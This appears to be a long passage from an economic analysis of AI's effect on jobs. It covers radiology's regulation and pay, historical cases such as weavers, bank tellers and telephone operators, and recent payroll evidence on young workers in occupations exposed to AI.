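Demand has kept growing since. Radiologists' caseloads rose by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, according to figures that Quiroz-Gutierrez took from the *Journal of the American College of Radiology*. Some of this growth came from an ageing population that needs more scans and from wider health insurance coverage after the Affordable Care Act of 2010, rather than from cheaper or faster reading. If faster reading leads doctors to order more scans, other occupations with unmet demand can hope for similar growth. But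 if the growth comes from an ageing population, radiologists were lucky in their timing, and translators or programmers have no reason to expect similar help.

AI can also create work for radiologists by helping to produce images. René Vidal, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNN that AI can produce high-quality MRI scans from fewer measurements, so each patient spends less time in the machine and a hospital can scan more people in a day. Someone then has to read the additional scans. AI may plausibly have increased demand this way, though nobody has shown how much of the 25 percent it accounts for. Growth in scanning explains the shortage well, but most of that growth would probably have happened without AI.

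### Rules that require a physician

The FDA divides imaging software into assistive tools, whose output a physician must review, and autonomous tools, which may give a result without that review. To sell an assistive tool, a company has to show that it performs as well as those already on the market. For an autonomous tool, the company must also show that the software will reject images it cannot handle, such as blurred ones or those from an unusual scanner. The standard is higher because, when no physician checks the results, a hidden fault could harm thousands of patients before anyone notices. A company that retrains its model has to apply again, so the approved version often lags behind the best available one.

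IDx-DR, which looks for eye damage caused by diabetes, is one of the few autonomous tools the FDA has cleared, but the clearance is narrow. The patient must be an adult with no earlier diagnosis of such damage. The software needs two photographs of the back of the eye, each at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, and if glare or poor focus spoils them, it must stop and refer the patient to a specialist. In Europe, ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, has been approved since 2022 to report on chest X-rays by itself when it finds nothing abnormal. It leaves the rest to a radiologist.

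Even when software is allowed to read scans, insurers may not pay for its readings. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for poorer Americans, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. A hospital that let software make it would lose that income and, in most cases, its insurance against lawsuits. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of American malpractice payouts, and insurers fear that one faulty program could injure many patients at once. Mousa found that standard insurance contracts now often cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, and that the insurer Berkley calls its clause an "Absolute AI Exclusion". The maker of IDx-DR addressed the liability problem by promising to compensate clinics for the software's mistakes, provided they had used it exactly as the FDA prescribes.

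These rules protect physicians in general, and radiologists only indirectly. *Imaging market share analysis shows 28% of image interpretation performed by non-radiologists* reports that, in 123 million Medicare claims from 2022, radiologists read 97 percent of the CT scans but 77 percent of the X-rays and only 34 percent of the ultrasounds. Other clinicians, such as heart specialists, read the rest. If AI made a difficult scan easy to interpret, a hospital could keep a physician's signature on the report and still need fewer radiologists. Po-Hao Chen, a radiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, told CNN he worried that hospitals might be tempted to replace a specialist with a primary care doctor, or a doctor with a nurse. In Autor and Thompson's terms, AI would have removed the expert part of the job and let more people do the rest.

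### A hospital chief's proposal

On 25 March 2026 Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, told a panel that regulation was the main obstacle to replacing radiologists with AI. "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment," he said, "if we are ready to do the regulatory challenge." Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace* reports that he was thinking particularly of breast screening. AI would read each mammogram first, and radiologists would look only at those it flagged. Katz asked the other hospital chiefs on the panel why they shouldn't all press New York State to allow this. Sandra Scott, who heads a small Brooklyn hospital with little money to spare, said it would be "a game-changer".

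In support, David Lubarsky, head of the Westchester Medical Center network, said that for women not at high risk, a negative result from the AI his hospitals use is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. That sounds almost perfect partly because breast cancer is rare. If 80 of 10,000 women had cancer, a clinic that declared all 10,000 healthy would be wrong only 80 times. Missing 3 of those 80 cancers would still be an excellent result. But women at lower risk have fewer cancers to miss, and the figure is reliable only if the hospital followed them long enough to learn which negative results were wrong. Lubarsky also gave no figure for false alarms, which determine how many mammograms would go back to a radiologist.

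Some radiologists reacted angrily. Mohammed Suhail, a San Diego radiologist, told Radiology Business that reading scans by AI alone "would immediately result in patient harm and death", and accused hospitals of being happy to cut costs at patients' expense as long as it was legal. Doctors Council (2026), the union that represents doctors in Katz's hospitals, urged management to "value healers over algorithms". The three radiologists interviewed in *Radiologists Respond to CEO Claim of AI Replacing Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) were calmer. Nicholas Galante expected AI to leave more time for hard cases and perhaps for life outside work. Andrew Del Gaizo, who also works for an AI company, expected the role to change. Marc Succi of Harvard Medical School compared radiologists to airline pilots, saying he would still choose a plane with two pilots on board even though aircraft have long been able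 to fly almost by themselves.

Katz wants to save money and the radiologists want to keep their work, so neither side is a neutral judge of the software. Suhail's claim is too strong for breast screening, where AI alone found almost as many cancers as two radiologists in the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study. But Katz spoke of replacing "a great deal" of radiologists, and screening mammograms are a small part of what they read. There is much less evidence for letting AI clear ordinary CT and MRI scans by itself. Succi's comparison with pilots also gives optimists less support than he may have intended. Pilots keep their jobs because regulators and passengers insist on having them, so their security is no reason for translators to feel secure.

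The dispute shows that at least some employers would replace radiologists' readings with AI's if they could. The usual account, in which hospitals adopt AI and find they want more radiologists, leaves this out.

### A limited number of training places

The number of radiologists is a poor measure of the demand for them, because it can change only slowly. Entry requires a medical degree, a licence and a residency of five or six years. APDR, the association of radiology programme directors, counted about 2,000 applicants for diagnostic residency places in 2026, so the number of places limits entry more than the number of applicants does. That may become less true in future, because the number of applicants has fallen by 15.5 percent since 2023, and 25 diagnostic places stayed empty in 2026, compared with one in 2022. Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas, told Quiroz-Gutierrez she worried that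 talk of AI would put students off and make the shortage worse, but the figures do not show why fewer students applied.

Suppose a region has 100 radiologists, but its hospitals would like to employ 120 at a salary of $500,000. The hospitals compete for staff, so pay rises above $500,000 until they want only 100. Now AI reduces the number they want at any given salary by a tenth. At $500,000 they would still like to employ 108, which is more than there are, so all 100 radiologists keep their jobs. Their pay, however, falls or rises less than it would have, so in an occupation with a shortage, pay is a better test of AI's effect than employment.

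Radiologists have done well on that test since 2015, but not before. Medscape's first survey, in 2011, put their average pay at $350,000, according to Radiology Business' *Radiology rises to the No. 3 highest paid specialty, surpassing cardiology*. Mousa's comparison implies a figure of about $351,000 for 2015, so pay was flat for several years and fell after inflation. It then rose by half over the next ten years, while consumer prices rose by about a third. *The U.S. Radiologist Workforce* (2025), a review by a panel of experts, describes earlier swings of this kind, in which fears of too many radiologists were followed by shortages. The job market for radiologists had only recently been weak when Hinton remarked in 2016 that there were plenty of them already.

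Pay can also rise because supply has shrunk. The American College of Radiology reports that 1.1 percent of radiologists left the profession in 2014 and 2.5 percent in 2022, and it suspects burnout. In a profession of 38,000, that increase means about 530 more departures a year, which offsets more than a third of the new training places. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist who co-founded the company Rad AI, said that the number of scans keeps rising while the payment for each keeps falling. He used to read 150 to 200 studies in a night shift.

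The rise in radiologists' pay is strong evidence that AI has not yet made their work much less valuable to hospitals. But pay would have risen anyway, because an older population needs more scans and more radiologists are leaving, so the rise is only weak evidence that AI has made their work more valuable.

### Which jobs resemble radiology

Mousa argues that other sophisticated knowledge jobs resemble radiology because they too combine varied tasks, serious consequences and elastic demand, so better software should at first lead to more human work. Mousa's counterexample is content moderation, the removal of harmful or forbidden posts from social media, where machines make 94 percent of the decisions at Facebook and 98 percent at Instagram. These percentages overstate how much human work machines have taken over. Platforms that large could never have paid people to check every post, so no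 person would have made many of the automated decisions.

Critics of this reasoning think radiologists are still in demand mainly because of legal protection. A patient cannot lawfully buy a diagnosis from someone without a licence. Insurers pay for a physician's reading even when software could have produced it, so a hospital that buys the software pays for both. A hospital that uses the software without a physician risks a lawsuit that its insurance will not cover. Few other workers have even one of these protections. The reader who brought up remote radiologists also made this argument, and expected software developers, who have no such protection, to fare differently.

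But the rules may exist because the tools are weak. If AI could read any scan as safely as a physician, regulators and insurers would have less reason to require a physician. Computer-aided detection supports this view, because it had official approval and extra Medicare payments and still replaced none of radiologists' reading. The software's limits are therefore enough to explain why AI did not replace radiologists for most of the past decade, even without the rules.

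Breast screening now looks different, because the software there is accurate enough that hospital chiefs want to use it without a radiologist, but the rules stop them. The law may also have slowed the tools' development, since a company has little reason to develop autonomous software that no insurer will pay for. As the technology improves, the law will probably explain more of radiologists' job security. Europe, where ChestLink is legally permitted, could provide a test. If the law were the main obstacle, hospitals there should be handing over their normal chest X-rays, but if weak tools were the only obstacle, permission would change little.

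Rules also set the standard that a machine has to meet. In radiology, it must be about as good as a physician before it may work alone. Where no such rule exists, customers decide what is good enough, and many will accept a rougher translation that is instant and costs almost nothing. AI can therefore take work from translators while it is still clearly worse than they are. This weakens the inference Gans and Mousa draw from the canary in the coal mine. Radiology was unusually easy to automate technically but unusually hard in every other way, so its survival is not good evidence about jobs that are technically harder to automate but present employers with fewer other obstacles.

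Software development shares radiology's main advantage, a large unmet demand, if Huang is right that cheaper code will lead companies to attempt more. But it lacks radiology's legal protection, and people can enter it without a degree, so a fall in demand could quickly affect hiring as well as pay. Customer service has neither unmet demand nor legal protection if Hinton is right about call centres. Translators are protected in a few areas, such as court documents, where clients may need a certified person. The comparison below consists of rough judgements, except for the radiology rules and the moderation percentages, and jobs vary within each occupation.

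| Occupation | Licence required | Who bears the cost of mistakes | Elasticity of demand | Share of tasks AI can do | Limits on entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology | Yes, in every US state | Physician, hospital and their insurers; policies often exclude AI working alone | Probably high so far, mainly in response to waiting time | Moderate in hospitals, higher for remote readers | Strict: medical degree, then a limited number of residency places |
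| Software development | No | Usually the company that sells or runs the software | Probably high | High for writing code, lower for deciding what to build | Few |
| Customer service | Rarely | The company; small for most enquiries | Probably low | High for routine enquiries, lower for disputes | Very few |
| Translation | Rarely, except for some official documents | Client or agency; serious in law and medicine | High for cheap text, but machines can meet much of the new demand | High for ordinary text, lower for literary and legal work | Few beyond knowing the languages |
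| Content moderation | No | The platform; varies by country | Low; depends more on the number of posts and on regulation | Very high: 94 to 98 percent of decisions on Facebook and Instagram | Very few |

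## What earlier machines did to the occupations they entered

The automation of radiology is too recent to have an outcome, but the automation of weaving, bank telling and telephone switching is old enough to study. People draw opposite conclusions from these cases about what machines do to jobs because the three occupations fared so differently.

### Weavers

In 1802 an American weaver worked one handloom. By 1902 a weaver tended seven or eight power looms and produced over 25 times as much cloth in an hour, as Bessen (2008) calculates in *More Machines or Better Machines?*, which cut the labour in each yard by 96 percent. *Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015) puts the reduction over the century at 98 percent. By either estimate machines took over nearly all of the work, yet factories employed more weavers than before because the lower price of cloth attracted so many new buyers.

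The work that remained also became more valuable, since a weaver now had to coordinate several machines. Bessen attributes much of the saving in labour to the knowledge and skills weavers acquired rather than to inventions. But factory wages stagnated for decades, until the industry had standardised its skills and training. Weavers' wages rose sharply compared with other workers' only late in the century.

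Bessen's count of factory jobs leaves out the people who wove by hand. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) report in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that power looms displaced several hundred thousand artisan weavers in Britain, and that the factories replaced them with fewer, lower-paid workers. Weavers' real wages did not rise for decades, although cotton became one of the country's largest industries. The economist David Ricardo at first expected machinery to help workers but changed his mind, probably because of what was happening in textiles.

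The handloom weavers could not simply change jobs, according to a summary of this research from MIT's Stone Center (2026). Spinning, the closest alternative, already used machines. Repairing power looms created some work, but far too little. For the first two decades of the century, cotton factories grew too slowly to take on many weavers, and no other industry was booming, least of all in Lancashire, where many weavers lived. In 1820 Britain still had twice as many handloom weavers as factory workers. Factory employment grew quickly only when other kinds of factory work expanded in the 1820s.

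Whether weaving counts as a success depends on whether one looks at the occupation or at the people in it, because a handloom weaver who lost their livelihood in 1815 did not benefit from the good factory wages of 1890.

### Bank tellers

Economists who doubt that automation destroys jobs often cite the cash machine. American banks installed the first ones in the 1970s and many more from the mid-1990s. The machines took over two of a teller's most common tasks, paying out cash and accepting deposits. Between 1988 and 2004 the number of tellers in an average urban branch fell from 20 to 13. But branches had become cheaper to run, so banks competing for customers opened more, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent. Tellers handled less cash and spent more time getting to know customers, especially small businesses, and selling them financial products.

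On these figures the two changes almost cancel out. A hundred branches with 20 tellers each employ 2,000 people, and 143 branches with 13 each employ 1,859, which is 7 percent fewer. But Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, found that the national number of full-time-equivalent tellers had grown by 2 percent a year since 2000, faster than the labour force. Cash machines explain only part of this growth, because in 1994 Congress also allowed banks to open branches in other states.

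Bessen wrote in 2016 that the cash machine "may be more a representative example than an exception". But the number of tellers fell 38 percent in a decade, from 397,607 in 2014 to 248,195 in 2024, according to Data USA's *Tellers*. (The site calls this an annual rate, but it is the total for the decade, about 4.6 percent a year.) The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* lists 339,200 jobs in 2025 and projects 294,500 in 2035, a fall of 13 percent. The official count is higher than Data USA's because it uses different methods, so the difference does not indicate a recovery.

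The bureau also expects 26,800 teller openings a year, all to replace people who leave. Banks can therefore keep hiring every year while the occupation loses 44,700 jobs over the decade, much as the claims office could shrink without dismissing anyone.

The second wave of technology hurt tellers in a way the first had not. Customers began to pay in cheques with their phones and stopped visiting, so banks closed branches. Much of the personal work that was supposed to protect tellers depended on customers coming in for something else, so it declined without being automated. Newer cash machines and video kiosks are also reducing the number of tellers each branch needs. In the 1990s, growth in the number of branches made up for the smaller staff at each one, but now both the number of branches and the number of tellers per branch are falling.

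### Telephone operators

In 1920, telephone operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. About 2 percent of working women in the United States were operators. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) reports that operators at one time made up over half of the workforce of AT&T, the dominant telephone company. The work became harder as the network grew. An exchange with 10,000 subscribers has about 50 million possible pairs of callers, and calls in big cities had to pass through several exchanges. AT&T therefore began to install dial telephones, which let callers operate the switches themselves.

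AT&T's regional companies converted to dial service one city at a time, and the timing did not always depend on the city itself. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, and Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, in March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used these differences in timing to measure the effects of automation. They took the dates from company archives and 26,000 newspaper pages and matched them with complete census returns from 1910 to 1940. Their main comparison covers 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched by 1940. If young women's employment changed in cities that switched, but not in cities of similar size that still had manual exchanges, automation is the likely cause.

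The number of young women working as telephone operators fell by 50 to 80 percent as soon as a city switched to dial service, and it did not recover. This eliminated nearly 2 percent of the jobs held by young, white, American-born women. AT&T recruited most of its operators from this group and hired no Black operators until after 1940. Many more women lost the chance to become operators, because up to 40 percent of operators left each year and had to be replaced. At that rate, a company that needs 100 operators hires 40 new ones a year, or 400 in a decade.

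For a decade, the national totals concealed these losses.

| | 1910 | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators in the telephone industry | 73,000 | 135,000 | 182,000 | 153,000 |
| Share who were young, white, American-born women | 72% | 69% | 59% | 28% |
| Switchboard operators in other industries | 2,400 | 5,700 | 22,800 | 41,200 |
| AT&T telephones with a dial | none | few | 32% | 60% |

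During the 1920s the number of operators in the telephone industry grew by 35 percent, even as almost a third of AT&T's telephones switched to dialling. Americans were making more calls, and most cities still had manual exchanges. In 1940 the country still had only about 5 percent fewer operators than in 1930, counting those at the switchboards of hotels, hospitals and other firms. There was a clearer change in who held the jobs, as dialling removed the simple local calls on which beginners worked and left long-distance calls, information and emergencies, for which companies wanted experienced women.

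#### The operators in post

To learn what happened to the women who already had these jobs, Feigenbaum and Gross had to find them again ten years later, when many had married and changed their names. They traced about 27,500 operators using family trees that relatives and amateur historians had built on the website FamilySearch. They compared these women with working women of similar age and family circumstances from the same neighbourhoods, and with operators in cities that had not switched.

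Operators whose city switched were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators ten years later, a drop of about a third from the usual rate. Few of them found other work in the telephone industry or at a private switchboard. Those over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all. This effect was smaller and less certain for younger women, because many would have left work within ten years anyway. Those who still had a job were in occupations that paid about 5 percent less than the occupations of comparable operators elsewhere, and they were more likely to have moved away.

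A government survey from 1933, which Feigenbaum and Gross cite, covered 78 telephone operators who lost their jobs in two cities. A year later, the telephone company had rehired 18 of them, and 33 had found work elsewhere, for instance in shops, offices and factories. Many had been unemployed in between and then earned less. The other 27, about a third, had no new job on record.

#### The young women who came later

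Women who reached working age after the switch fared better. The share of young women in work barely changed (by 0.03 percentage points), and they were no more likely to be married or still in school. The employment estimate is the result people usually quote, but it is imprecise. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.8 points to a rise of about 0.9. The lost operator jobs amounted to 0.66 points, so the employment rate alone is not enough to rule out that nothing replaced them.

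The growth of other occupations is better evidence. Among young women with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points after a switch, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 and the share working as typists and secretaries by 0.5. Women in their early twenties often got office jobs that paid about as well as operating a switchboard. Teenagers more often became waitresses and earned less.

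Feigenbaum and Gross tried to establish why this demand appeared. Cheaper telephone service cannot explain it, because telephone companies usually raised their rates after a switch, and dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone a year. The young women did not push other groups out of office and restaurant jobs either. Wages did not clearly fall, though the data are too rough to rule out a change of 10 percent in either direction. Most of the new secretarial work was in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. This suggests that employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire, which is the task model's reinstatement effect at the level of a town.

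The recovery did not happen everywhere, because it depended on other employers wanting to hire at the time. Employment fell after a switch where the Depression had hit hardest, and cities that depended on manufacturing, which mostly hired men, also seem to have created fewer new jobs for young women.

### Why the three occupations fared differently

Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) attribute such differences to how much of a job a technology can do. Demand for the workers falls sharply if it does almost everything, as automatic switching did, but falls less or may even rise if it does only a narrow set of tasks. This explanation fits tellers and operators but not weavers, whose numbers grew even though machines took over at least 96 percent of their work.

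Weavers had a task that grew with output, because every extra yard of cloth took a little of their time. Local telephone operators had no such task once callers could dial local calls themselves. In this respect, a scan that a radiologist still has to read is like a yard of cloth, and a normal chest X-ray that ChestLink reports by itself is like a dialled call.

It also mattered who kept the savings. Competition among cloth makers brought down the price of cloth, while banks competed by opening branches. AT&T had little competition in most cities and used its investment in the new equipment to justify higher rates, so lower prices did little to raise demand, even for the calls that still needed an operator. Because Medicare sets fees, hospitals are more like AT&T than like cotton mills in this respect.

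### The census count

In Bessen's census count, automation eliminated only one of 271 occupations, elevator operator. This result is less reassuring than it sounds, though people often cite it to argue against alarm about automation.

The count includes only occupations that disappeared entirely by 2010, so it does not measure how much the others declined. American weaving mills lost about 95 percent of their production workers after 1958, but weaving counts as a survivor because it still exists. Telephone operators count as survivors too. When an occupation becomes very small, the census merges it with others, and Bessen checked each merger to avoid counting a relabeled occupation as lost.

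The result also depends on how automation is defined. Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* reports that 32 other occupations disappeared because demand for them fell and five because their technology became obsolete. Including elevator operators, 38 occupations disappeared, or 14 percent of the list. Bessen attributes the loss of telegraph operators to obsolescence. They also lost their work to a better machine, but it sent messages in another way instead of doing their tasks. Bessen also excludes self-service, such as airline kiosks, because the customer takes over the work. By that definition, some of the tellers' recent losses would not count as automation either.

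In Bessen's statistics for 1980 to 2013, employment in an occupation with average computer use grew about 1.7 percent a year faster than it would have without computers. But an occupation grew more slowly if other workers in its industry used computers heavily, and allowing for this reduced the gain to 0.45 percent a year. For example, desktop publishing software let designers set type themselves, so publishers hired more designers and fewer typesetters. A study of designers alone would have found that computers create jobs. Bessen's figures are correlations, and growing occupations may simply have bought more computers, but the figures show why growth in one occupation is weak evidence about employment in related ones.

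### Industrial robots

The telephone study covers one machine and one job, while *Robots and Jobs* (2020), by Acemoglu and Restrepo, examines how robots in general affected local employment of every kind. They divided the United States into commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work. They then estimated how many robots each zone was likely to have received, based on its mix of industries and how fast robots spread through each industry. A zone with many car plants, for example, had a high estimate. According to Robohub, the robot data cover 19 industries and come from an industry group in Frankfurt.

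One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. If about 60 percent of people have jobs, there are about 1,670 people for every thousand workers, so a fall of 0.2 percentage points means a little over three jobs lost per robot. Brown, who summarised the study for MIT's Sloan School of Management, puts the total loss at about 400,000 jobs. That is well under 1 percent of American employment, but the losses were much heavier in car-making regions than elsewhere.

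Acemoglu and Restrepo checked whether factories already in decline had bought robots, in which case the robots would not be the cause of the job losses. In the 2017 version of the paper, they found that the most exposed zones had not been on a different path before 1990. They also separated the effect of robots from the effects of imports from China and Mexico, offshoring and other computer equipment. The 2017 estimates for employment ranged from 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points, so the published figure is near the lower end. Comparing zones is not enough to give a national total, because cheaper goods also benefit places without robots, and the researchers have to estimate by how much.

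Studies elsewhere differ on the net effect, according to a review by Feigenbaum and Gross. One they cite, by Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues, found that robots also reduced manufacturing jobs in Germany, but that growth in service jobs made up for the loss. The German result resembles what happened in most American towns after the telephone switch. Robots replaced factory work in both Germany and the United States, but the findings differ on how much new work appeared nearby, which depends on other factors besides the robots.

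### New job titles

*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) estimates that most workers in the United States are now in specialties that did not exist in 1940. The share usually quoted is about 60 percent.

Autor and colleagues identified new job titles by comparing each edition of a Census Bureau index with the one before. When Americans fill in the census, they describe their jobs in their own words, and clerks look these up in the index of about 30,000 titles. The Bureau adds new titles as they turn up, such as "Technician, fingernail" in 2000 and "Solar photovoltaic electrician" in 2018. It can add a title long after people start doing the work. Orville and Wilbur Wright called themselves bicycle merchants in 1900 and inventors of aeroplanes in 1910, but "Airplane Designer" did not get its own entry until 1950.

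Autor and colleagues acknowledge that many new titles describe a specialised form of an older job, or a small trade that has grown. People cared for fingernails long before 2000, for example, and the job title appeared when enough of them did it for a living. The majority figure therefore shows how much the content of work has changed, but it does not mean that more than half of Americans would be unemployed without invention.

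Their more useful result is about where new work comes from. They compared the text of American patents since 1920 with descriptions of occupations. If a patent resembled what an occupation produces, they counted it as augmentation, meaning that it might create demand for new expertise. If it resembled the tasks workers do, they counted it as automation. A 1999 patent for repairing fingernails counted as augmentation, and a 1976 patent for a mail-processing machine counted as automation. The method is imperfect. For example, it counts a 1979 patent for a wash-and-wear coat as automation of laundry work, though the coat reduces the need for laundries without doing any laundering.

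Occupations with much augmentation gained new titles, and their employment grew. Automation reduced employment in an occupation and did not lead to new titles there. To test whether the inventions were the cause, Autor and colleagues used breakthroughs from two decades earlier to predict later patents, and the results held. This suggests that automating a job does not itself generate new tasks for the people in it. New work may still appear, but usually because of another invention or because demand has grown, as it did for services an ageing population needs.

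From 1940 to 1980, much new work was in factories and offices and paid middling wages. Since then it has been mainly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in badly paid services. The losses from automation also seem to have grown since 1980 while the gains from augmentation have not, although Autor and colleagues warn that their measures are too crude to be certain of this. This pattern agrees with the weak reinstatement that Acemoglu and Restrepo found after 1987 using a quite different method.

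Total employment has recovered even from enormous job losses. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) point out that farming provided 40 percent of American jobs at the start of the twentieth century and provides under 2 percent today. They also find that the American labour market was calmer from 1990 to 2017 than at any other time in almost 150 years, so people whose experience of work dates from that period may underestimate how quickly occupations can change. The recovery often did little for those who had lost their work. Handloom weavers could not wait for other factories to expand, and many telephone operators over 25 never returned to work, although the next generation of young women found jobs as typists and waitresses.

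An occupation can also grow for a long time after the machines arrive and then shrink. The number of telephone operators rose during the first ten years of dial service, and the number of bank tellers did not fall for more than thirty years after the first cash machines.

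## Employment and hiring since the arrival of generative AI

Economists have decades of data on what happened to weavers, bank tellers and telephone operators after machines arrived, but only four years of data on generative AI, starting with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code on request. Employment in the United States has grown over those four years, both overall and in most of the work that AI can do. But companies have hired fewer people in their early twenties to do that work. Economists disagree about how large this decline is nationally and how much of it AI has caused.

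### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs the payroll for American firms that together employ over 26 million workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used its anonymised records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They included only firms that were ADP customers throughout, because otherwise a new customer would look like a burst of hiring. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using GPT-4's ratings of how much a language model could help with each task.

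For workers of all ages, the records show little sign of displacement. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment grew about 6 percent in the whole sample and about 4 percent in the most exposed group of occupations.

The number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the shortfall at 19 percent, compared with what young workers' employment in the exposed groups would have been if it had grown as fast as in the others. Meanwhile, the number of workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent.

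Almost half of the 19 percent gap comes from growth in less exposed occupations rather than job losses in exposed ones. The total number of young workers in the sample fell by only 2 percent. Exposed occupations employed 57 percent of these workers in 2022, so the decline there eliminated about 6 percent of young people's jobs, while growth elsewhere added about 4 percent.

Total employment can also be healthy despite the gap. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and only slightly more than half of them work in exposed occupations. A 19 percent shortfall among young workers in exposed occupations is therefore only about 1 percent of all employment.

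The published gap has risen with each version of the study, from 13 percent in August 2025 to 16 percent in that November's revision, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), and then to 19 percent. The increase is smaller than it seems, because the first two figures came from a statistical model that allowed for changes affecting a whole firm, while the 19 percent is a simple comparison of two groups. By the simple comparison, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025 and widened by four percentage points over the next eleven months.

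### Fewer hires and the kind of use

The rate at which young workers in exposed occupations left their employers fell after 2022, at least as much as it did for young workers in the least exposed occupations, and they did not lose their jobs more often than before. The two groups differed in hiring. If AI is the reason, it is replacing workers by reducing hiring, as in the claims office.

A modest cut in hiring is enough to produce a decline of this kind. Suppose a company has 1,000 junior staff, of whom 40 percent leave or move up each year, and it normally hires 400 replacements. If it hires 360 a year instead, it will have 960 juniors after one year, 936 after two and 922 after three. Its junior staff will have shrunk by about 8 percent without any dismissals.

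Layoffs may still play some part. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of unemployment insurance claims in California that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed occupations.

The decline is concentrated in occupations where people delegate tasks to AI. Anthropic publishes data on conversations with its model Claude, classified by whether the user delegates the task or works on it with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used these data to give each occupation one score for automation and another for complementary use. Employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations whose automation score was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between occupations. It was about 4 points lower for those aged 26 to 30, and the difference was smaller still for older workers. Complementary use had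 no clear relation to employment growth among young workers, but employment of workers aged 41 to 49 grew about 2 points faster where such use was more common.

This pattern is the best evidence in the study that AI is involved, because higher interest rates or a weak market for graduates would not obviously affect occupations differently depending on how people use a chatbot. But the scores are based on conversations, not staffing decisions. If an analyst has Claude write an entire report, that counts as automation even if the analyst then produces twice as many reports and the employer hires a second analyst.

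Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is best at codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, and weaker at tacit knowledge, which they acquire through practice. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge, while experienced workers have both. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely more on codified knowledge, but the relationship is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation who have a degree. Employment of older workers grew faster in occupations that rely more on tacit knowledge, and that relationship remains significant after the same adjustment.

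Pay has changed much less than employment. Base salaries followed similar paths in more and less exposed occupations, both for new recruits and for people who stayed in their jobs. Base salary excludes bonuses and company shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed occupations, so these figures may miss some changes in pay. Employers are also slow to change wages. Under Autor and Thompson's theory, AI could also be removing simple tasks in some jobs and expert tasks in others, with opposite effects on pay.

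### Education, the pandemic and national surveys

Occupations exposed to AI also differ from others in many other ways. To find out how much these differences matter, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, allowing for one difference at a time. They used data from firms with records going back to 2018.

| Difference allowed for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 | 95% margin of error |
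|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | ±8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 points | ±9 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points | ±10 |
| All three | −8.0 points | ±11 |

Allowing for education is the only adjustment that makes a large difference. It halves the gap, and what remains is not clearly different from zero. It is unclear which figure is more accurate. If AI mainly replaces knowledge taught at university, it affects young people through their education, and allowing for education hides a real effect. If employers lost interest in young graduates for some other reason, such as poorer schooling during the pandemic, the smaller figure is closer to the truth. The first interpretation has some support, because among occupations in which fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees, the most exposed also shrank while the least exposed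 grew.

The pandemic creates another difficulty, because young people's employment in exposed occupations had already risen and fallen before ChatGPT. Compared with the least exposed occupations, it rose about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020 and has fallen about 30 points since. The first 13 points of the fall had reversed the earlier rise by November 2022. The other 17 points came later and took employment below its pre-pandemic level, which a simple return to normal would not explain.

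The most serious problem is that the gap is much smaller in the American Community Survey, a large government survey meant to represent the whole population. The survey's figures end in 2024, so this comparison covers only 2022 to 2024.

| Gap between most and least exposed occupations, ages 22–25 | ADP payrolls | National survey |
|---|---|---|
| All industries | −13.2 points | −2.2 points |
| Professional services, information and finance | −23.1 points | −21.3 points |
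| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 points | +24.5 points |

The national figure is so small that it could be zero. The two sources match closely for offices in professional services, information and finance, but differ for schools, hospitals and government. Part of the difference may be an artefact, because the Census Bureau changed how it estimates immigration and advises against comparing totals across those years. But ADP's customers are also larger than typical American firms, and young people they no longer hire may be finding similar work elsewhere. The payroll study is therefore good evidence of a sharp decline in the white-collar industries, but poor evidence of a 19 percent nationwide shortfall in young workers' employment in exposed jobs.

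### Interest rates and the date of the decline

The Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Higher rates make it more expensive to borrow for expansion, and companies that expand less need fewer new workers. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a 2026 study by Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, who found that job advertisements fell more in occupations exposed to AI. They also found that this fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, which would mean that AI could not have started it.

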